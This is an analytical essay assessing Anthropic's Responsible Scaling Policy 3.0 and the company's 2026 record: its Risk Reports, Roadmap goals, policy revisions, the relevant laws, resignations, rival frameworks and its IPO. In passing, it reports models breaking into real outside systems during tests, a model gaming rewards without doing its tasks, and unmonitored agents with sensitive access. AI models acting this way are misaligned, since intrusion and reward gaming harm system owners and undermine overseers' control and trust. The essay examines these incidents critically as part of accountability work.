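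Ronen Shetelboim, the marketing chief at the security company Cycode, told Tarre that restricting one leading model "doesn't restrict the capability for long", because others soon catch up. This closely resembles Anthropic's argument for dropping the pause commitment. It also suits Cycode, which sells tools to defend against AI-assisted attacks. Even if he is right, a short delay can be valuable when defenders use it to fix their systems.

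Version 3.0 relies heavily on disclosure, so it matters how security professionals treat what AI companies publish. Craig Jones, chief security officer at Ontinue, thinks the risks Anthropic describes are real but that it selects and frames them in ways that "consistently serve their commercial positioning". Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* also calls AI companies' reports on misuse marketing, but it finds useful information in them and gives the companies some credit for their transparency. Both are discussing research on security threats, but the same caution applies to Risk Reports, because Anthropic decides what goes into them and benefits if readers conclude that it has the danger under control.

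Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real outside systems during security tests, which tested trust more directly than the policy change had. For a company that gives Claude access to its own network, the incidents are probably more worrying than the loss of the pause commitment. Disclosing them is evidence of Anthropic's candor, but it doesn't make the failures less serious. Hempel and Shetelboim spoke to Tarre before the first disclosure, so their comments can't show how it affected buyers' trust.

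By the end of November, Johnson (2026) had reported in CyberScoop, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, that the company was holding back a model while it strengthened safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the progress by January. Eadicicco (2026) covered the same decision for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, nine months after she and Duffy had reported that Anthropic was dropping its promise to pause.

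## What Anthropic still undertakes to do, and its record so far

Since February 2026, outsiders have had to judge Anthropic mainly by what it publishes about itself. The company replaced its pause commitment with promises to report regularly on the risks from its models, set public safety goals and accept some outside review. These promises are easier to check than a pledge to pause, because the conditions for a pause might never arise. Anthropic has now had nine months to act on them.

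### Who checks the commitments

The main duties in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, are these:

| Duty | Who judges compliance | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Anyone can check the date; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge the content | No stated penalty |
| Set Roadmap goals and report on them | Anthropic grades itself | Anthropic must discuss missed goals in its next Risk Report |
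| Get external review of a Risk Report, if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Trust asks | Anthropic's officers, board or Trust decide whether the redactions are significant | Reviewers can publish criticism but can't block a release |
| Commission a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures | An outside reviewer that Anthropic hires | No stated penalty, and no duty to publish the findings |
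| Let staff report violations, anonymously if they wish | The Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive or a board member | Anthropic must investigate, correct confirmed violations and tell the board about serious ones |
| Get approval from the board and the Trust when the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in going ahead | The board and the Trust | Either can withhold approval |

Nobody outside management can use the policy to stop a release, except under the last duty. Even then, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people whose decision the Trust could veto, interprets the policy and so has a large say in whether the Trust gets a vote.

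Employees are probably the best enforcers, because they can see what outsiders can't. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. In March 2026, Anthropic published a new reporting policy that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. But when Anthropic confirms a serious violation, it has to tell only the board, though it "may" also tell the public.

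The rules for external reviewers are fairly strict. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They see an almost complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The weakness is that the policy rarely requires external review.

### The first two Risk Reports

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) came out with version 3.0. The second report followed on 14 August, about ten days before the six-month deadline, and the next is due by mid-February 2027. Between the first two reports, Anthropic also published risk assessments of individual models, including one for Mythos Preview in April.

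METR (2026) harshly criticized the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. More seriously, METR thought the argument overlooked that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

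METR would "likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's reviewers can be candid, and Anthropic deserves credit for inviting a review that its policy didn't require. METR also expected the company to revise the report in response. But METR published its findings in May, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. If the risk had turned out to be higher, the review would have come too late to prevent the release.

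METR had earlier reviewed a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic wrote that report because, when it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report two weeks before it dropped the pause commitment.

The second report ran to 186 pages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that the Trust had the power to demand an external review of the report but had not, and that it should at least do so next time. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low", citing the summer's incidents in which its models had entered real systems. Mowshowitz was inclined to call the risk medium. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for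 security professionals, it did so with less conviction because its models had maxed out its best tests.

The most damaging disclosure concerned biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap when it wrote the February report. In August, it revised its February rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

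Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, in time for the release of Claude Opus 4. This had been the best evidence that it keeps expensive promises, but the evidence is weaker now because one of the main safeguards missed a large group of users for eleven months. It isn't clear that Anthropic broke the policy, because since October 2024 the rules had let it rely on access controls and monitoring for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, and contractors may have qualified. Still, outsiders who believed the safeguards were fully in place during those months were mistaken.

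Mowshowitz had doubted the value of Risk Reports and now says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it didn't have to. These included a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behavior, and a case of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. He still found many of the safety arguments weaker than he had expected, and became slightly less confident that the risk was low.

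Anthropic can report only the failures it finds, though. It took eleven months to find the gap in its filters, and it discovered the summer's break-ins after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. There is therefore stronger evidence of its candor than of its ability to notice problems.

### Roadmap goals

Anthropic (2026) keeps a Roadmap on its website, with a dated log of every change. By 19 October, the company had removed five goals from the Roadmap. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists four of these as achieved and one as retired.

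The clearest success is in red-teaming (attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses). Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it aimed to have an internal method by January 2027 that was at least as good as all of them combined. In October, it reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. The system took a day or two to do work that had taken people weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but the result is specific enough for others to examine once it publishes the details.

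Anthropic also finished a study of how long to keep customers' data, and did so three days early. It had promised to then either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and it chose the latter. Its proposals for policymakers were due on 1 July, and it recorded that goal as complete on 8 July.

Anthropic selected and started two long-term security projects by April, as planned, with mixed results. One was to explore what the company's work would look like under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. Ten days before the first deadline, in May, Anthropic postponed it to the end of September so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. Anthropic later judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", though it had not concentrated on the physical protections. The other project produced a working prototype that checks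 whether an output came from a particular set of model weights.

The goal Anthropic retired concerned Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic had promised to publish changes to the Constitution within 90 days of making them internally. In July, it changed the deadline to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text, which can be much later. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it loosened the promise. The goal also included thorough red-teaming of Anthropic's arguments that Claude is aligned, and a systematic check of its training data against the Constitution. In October, after the deadline for the goal had passed, Anthropic admitted that the red-teaming had been less extensive than it intended. It had also stopped running the data check routinely because the check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

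Anthropic never called these goals hard commitments, so it didn't break its word by missing part of one. It explained the miss publicly, which has some value but is easier than doing the missing work. In its policy, Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" weakening goals because it can't meet them.

Anthropic has harder goals due in 2027. By January, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage or theft. It also wants a system that can investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human help. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of its data centers to a large set of security upgrades due in July 2027.

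### Revisions after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. It called the changes in version 3.1 mostly clarifications, but over the four revisions it both tightened and loosened its obligations.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost now explicitly count as highly capable | Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count; Anthropic must seek internal feedback on Risk Reports, but no longer from "separate" reviewers |
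| 3.2, 29 April | The Trust can demand external review, must approve the reviewers and gets regular briefings | Nothing significant |
| 3.3, 26 May | The threshold for new weapons now covers disasters comparable to COVID-19, not just far worse ones | The same threshold now requires AI to replace scarce world-class experts, not just to help a team significantly |
| 3.4, 8 July | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction | The automated-research threshold is harder to reach; only 200 or more employees must see the full Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance; a report can leave out up to 30 days before publication |

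Version 3.2 is the most useful improvement, because it gives a body outside management some control over who reviews Anthropic's work. But the smaller audience for full Risk Reports weakens another check. Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and there may now be far fewer of them.

Anthropic also narrowed which unreleased models a report must cover. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model used only inside the company could require a report because of its weapons risk. By version 3.4, only extra risk from misalignment or automated research counted. The change makes some sense because the public can't use such a model, but the gap in the contractor filters shows that restricting access is not always a good substitute for other safeguards.

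The change to the automated-research threshold matters most, because that threshold determines when a model is "highly capable" and so when Anthropic might have to delay it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared the pace of AI progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 added a second comparison with the fastest sustained pace Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much.

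Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old speed because the easy improvements had run out, but help from AI models kept it at the old speed. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without that help, so Anthropic could have crossed the threshold in version 3.1. It wouldn't cross the one in version 3.4, because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, which steady progress doesn't show. This is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but in this example AI would be responsible for half of all progress and Anthropic would have no duty to act on it.

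Anthropic made this change one week before the cutoff date for models covered by its August report. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, any leading company will change the threshold or find another way around it. There is no good evidence that this happened here. By his account of the August report, Anthropic thought AI was speeding up its progress by somewhat less than a factor of two, which would have been below the threshold in either version. But outsiders have to take the company's word for this, as with the security change of May 2025.

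### Whether Anthropic has been in the lead

Anthropic has not judged any of its models to be highly capable. In February, it decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached the equivalent threshold in the old policy, but admitted that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on subjective assessments. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April, according to Rathod's (2026) summary. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reported that the model did not exceed the capabilities of the company's most capable model.

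The August report covered a harder case, an internal system called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must find the cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, so it concluded that Model 2 fell short of that level.

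That conclusion is plausible, and Mowshowitz agrees with it. But Anthropic chose the test and the passing score, and this is the same part of its risk assessment that METR found poorly supported in February.

Because no model has qualified, the duty to delay when Anthropic is in the lead has never applied, and the company hasn't had to say whether it has "clear evidence" that its competitors are well behind. Mowshowitz thinks Model 2 is probably the best model in the world, so this question could be difficult when it arises. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems will reach the threshold "as soon as early 2027", so the promise that replaced the pause commitment may apply for the first time within months.

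### Delays and restrictions

Anthropic has held back models and interrupted its own work several times this year, but apparently never because the RSP required it.

The best-known case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic didn't release to the public in April. It instead gave access to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, a program for defensive security work, and later to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The RSP didn't require Anthropic to limit access. The main concern was hacking, for which the policy has no threshold. Its thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

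Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 either. Mowshowitz guesses that it might be too specialized for general use, too dangerous, or likely to help competitors move faster. Before using it widely inside the company, Anthropic reviewed it and tried it in places with better controls. This was a sensible precaution, because a model can do damage inside a company even if it is never released.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview in February after the model started finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April, the company stopped all changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practice on, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of these environments. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability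 and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

After the incidents in July, Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. It also stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still out of use at the end of August. These steps must have slowed the company's work and cost it money. Anthropic described them as responses to specific failures and did not cite the RSP.

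The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November, while it strengthened safeguards against hacking, looks most like what the old policy promised. The company had a model it could sell but waited because it decided its protections weren't good enough. But the RSP still has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic did cite the summer's break-ins when it raised its misalignment rating, but for misalignment risks the policy mainly requires it to report what it finds, not to wait.

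Six weeks is probably too short to count as the extended pause that Mowshowitz said would make him admit he was wrong. Even so, the delay is better evidence about Anthropic's leaders than any wording in the policy, because they gave up something valuable while competitors kept working. But it doesn't help outsiders predict when the leaders will do so again. Someone reading version 3.4 in October could not have predicted this delay, and anyone who needs to plan around Anthropic's behavior must still rely mostly on its leaders' judgment.

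### What the law can enforce

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its model weights. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety or require a promise to pause.

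A company can largely escape a duty under SB 53 by rewriting its framework, though the new version doesn't excuse earlier violations. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that knowingly used a Risk Report to hide a serious danger could therefore be breaking the law, even though it publishes those reports voluntarily.

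In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53, and it describes the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy. It is therefore doubtful that version 3.0 weakened the company's legal duties, although a commenter on LessWrong had argued that it did. California could probably never have enforced the pause commitment unless the compliance framework also contained it.

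There is a reasonable case for having two documents, because a company might avoid ambitious promises if a state could fine it for missing one. But this also leaves the most ambitious promises with the least legal force. The compliance framework goes further than the RSP in one respect, by covering hacking and harmful manipulation. In its proposals for new laws, Anthropic also lists offensive cyber operations among the catastrophic risks that developers should have to address, so their absence from the RSP is increasingly hard to explain.

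New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it is not part of the record so far. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely. Large developers will have to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments removed a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have served part of the same purpose as the pause commitment. As in California, a company can revise its framework.

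European Union rules make it harder for Anthropic to abandon its safety commitments. Anthropic has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary but which companies sign to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. A signatory must write a safety framework and keep the EU's AI Office informed of changes. It can lower its standards somewhat, because it decides for itself which risks are acceptable. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks from them, and a company can't remove that duty by editing its own framework. The European Commission can also demand information and impose fines.

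Neither American law would require Anthropic to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. In August, the company said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace "as soon as possible". Under its Roadmap, Anthropic now has until 15 January 2027 to publish a proposal on how governments could control the speed of AI development, or to explain why it decided against one.

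## Effects on staff, rival companies and investors

Critics predicted that Anthropic would lose its staff's trust by dropping the pause commitment, and that rivals would use the change as an excuse to lower their own standards. By November 2026, several safety-minded researchers had left the company, its main rivals had weakened their own pledges to pause, and investors had bought its shares in a record offering. It is hard to show that version 3.0 caused any of these events.

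### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and, from 2026, at Anthropic. According to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), he had moved to Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach. He now wrote that both companies were "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that his main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI automatically improves its own abilities.

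Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That makes him more credible than most people who talk about the company.

In the statements these outlets quote, Coxon doesn't mention the dropped pledge. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) connected the two in a photo caption about Anthropic removing a pledge to halt development "from its charter", though the pledge was actually in the RSP. Coxon also made the same accusation against OpenAI, so a change at Anthropic can't fully explain it. At most, version 3.0 made his complaint harder to answer, because Anthropic no longer had a written promise to stop.

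Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), but some of its employees did. Evan Hubinger, who had answered a critic in 2023 by quoting the pause commitment, now leads the company's alignment science work. He wrote that Coxon was "correct", put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A separate Fortune article (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic and was speaking for himself. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, which is close to Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0.

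A month later, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter in the online publication Transformer urging people who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. Bengio (2026) argues that the companies have made safety research a lower priority, that they have lost control of some of their AI agents, and that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough. He rejects the idea that each company must build self-improving AI before a less responsible one does. This objection applies to the reasoning behind version 3.0, but he directs it at the whole industry and doesn't base his case on the broken pledge.

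Bengio has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that needs researchers. He also quotes what Coxon told TIME about colleagues who "have accepted that the whole race is happening" and try to make their own work as safe as they can. If Coxon is right, some employees may never have counted on a pause.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, and his reasons for leaving come closest to the dispute over the RSP. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. He wants safety frameworks to meet minimum standards and independent assessors to check that they do. Version 3.0 can be criticized on both points, but Benton never mentions it and writes that the problem is "not about one particular company".

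Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned before version 3.0 came out, following the release of Claude Opus 4.6. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* reports that he cited safety concerns and conflicts over values. The report does not link his resignation to version 3.0, though he could have had the change in mind, since drafts had been circulating among staff since late 2025.

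None of these three former employees is known to have given the dropped pledge as a reason for leaving. They had other concerns, including faster progress toward self-improving AI and the summer's incidents in which models broke into real systems. Three public departures are also weak evidence of how many people quietly left, or turned down a job, because of version 3.0. Most employees had a financial reason to stay until the share offering, and those who own shares still have a financial reason not to criticize the company.

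Staff concern was widespread by the summer. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, nearly a quarter of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day. The signatories work at several companies, so the number is better evidence of worry about the industry than of anger at Anthropic.

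### Changes at rival companies

GovAI's Williams and Freund had warned that rivals might use version 3.0 as an excuse. Four months after version 3.0 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited conditions about competitors. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". The institute asked Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments" and made a similar request of Anthropic.

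That fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that the others copied Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to have cited version 3.0 as a reason for changing their own frameworks. At least one of the exceptions also predates version 3.0. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI was following Anthropic's example there, it was following the escape clause from October 2024.

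The rivals' promises to stop became weaker, but their frameworks became fuller and improved in other respects. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, and Meta gave more detail about how it identifies risks. xAI also updated its framework, but the reviewers found nothing in it that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The institute notes that companies made these additions as American and European legal deadlines approached. Those deadlines are a likelier cause than anything Anthropic did.

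Williams and Freund had also hoped other companies would adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps. The institute lists neither among the rivals' recent progress.

By the summer, Anthropic's conditional position had become common. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. But the institute points out that these offers would take effect only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms. The companies did not specify what would start such a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

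Anthropic's defenders could reasonably see this as progress toward the industry-wide agreement that version 3.0 calls for. Mowshowitz's worry still applies, because each company now has the same reason not to go first. Benton adds that companies that agreed among themselves to hold back could currently face antitrust claims, so even sincere offers might require a change in the law.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes more broadly from the index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with something durable. That seems right, though it is uncertain how responsible Anthropic is. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy and the best known for caution, so its decision probably made it easier for other companies to defend their own retreats, even if none of them mentioned it.

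### Independent safety ratings

The institute publishes its index twice a year, which allows a rough comparison before and after version 3.0. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in each area, using absolute standards and choosing their own weights. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0.

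| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Safety framework grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
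| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic kept its grade and its first place. It also got the best grade for its safety framework, even though the institute's first recommendation to the company was to "reverse the RSP 3.0 walk-back on pause commitments" and restore the credibility of its commitments. The high ranking is more believable because the institute is hardly biased in Anthropic's favor on this subject.

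But the index is a poor measure of the effect of one broken pledge. Only four of its 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, and they cover how a company identifies, analyzes, treats and governs risks, not whether it keeps its promises. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use after the winter edition, and the reviewers criticized Anthropic's military work. Letter grades also hide small changes in score. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, though its new score is only 0.02 below the value of a C+.

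Anthropic still appears to have better safety practices than its rivals, though the standard isn't very high. In the winter edition, every company got a D or an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic led that category in July with a D+. People may still discount a company's promises even if it leads its field on these measures.

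### The prospectus

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company tells buyers that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. The seven founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

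The cover doesn't mention the RSP, but this structure determines who can change the policy. The board amends it, and ordinary shareholders can neither choose the Trust's directors nor outvote the founders. Investors therefore can't force the board to weaken the policy for the sake of faster releases, or to restore the pause commitment for the sake of safety.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and he thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. That weakens the most important outside check in the current RSP, the Trust's veto when Anthropic relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument.

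Anthropic's S-1 filing for investors ran to roughly 300 pages, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in it. Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down how much it would pay for safety.

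Buyers did get a fairly clear answer about pausing, though. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it still won't slow down alone. He also reports that its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Coxon resigned over AI improving AI, which would also probably make Anthropic's models "highly capable" under the RSP. So the company has told investors that its success depends on reaching the point where its remaining duties to delay could apply.

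Pausing would be expensive by then. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Mowshowitz calculates that it has $131 billion on hand, which would pay for a long pause at most companies, but that it has also committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), Rohan Sharma advises investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would remain if Anthropic missed a revenue target. The six-week delay Anthropic announced in November was a mild test of this, because it postponed income but didn't threaten the company.

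### The share offering

Any trust Anthropic lost in February didn't stop it from raising money. It went public on 19 November with a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading, compared with the $380 billion at which investors had valued it around the time of version 3.0.

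The offering shows that investors expected Anthropic to make a lot of money and were willing to accept the founders' control, but not that they believed its safety commitments. A pause would have reduced their returns, so some may have preferred a company that no longer promised one. Investors can also sell their shares on any trading day, while an employee who moved across the country for a job can't reverse that decision as easily.

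Customers' spending is slightly better evidence, since businesses rely on Anthropic every day. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by its standards. He blamed unpopular models, concerns about how Anthropic keeps customers' data, and a strong competing model from OpenAI. He didn't list the broken pledge as a cause, although he is one of its main critics.

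Anthropic was still private in February, so no daily share price shows how investors reacted to version 3.0. The price since November has moved for other reasons. It fell below $83 within a week of the offering, as Terrats (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, and by 4 December it was about 45% above that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Investors' trust in a safety policy is unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks.
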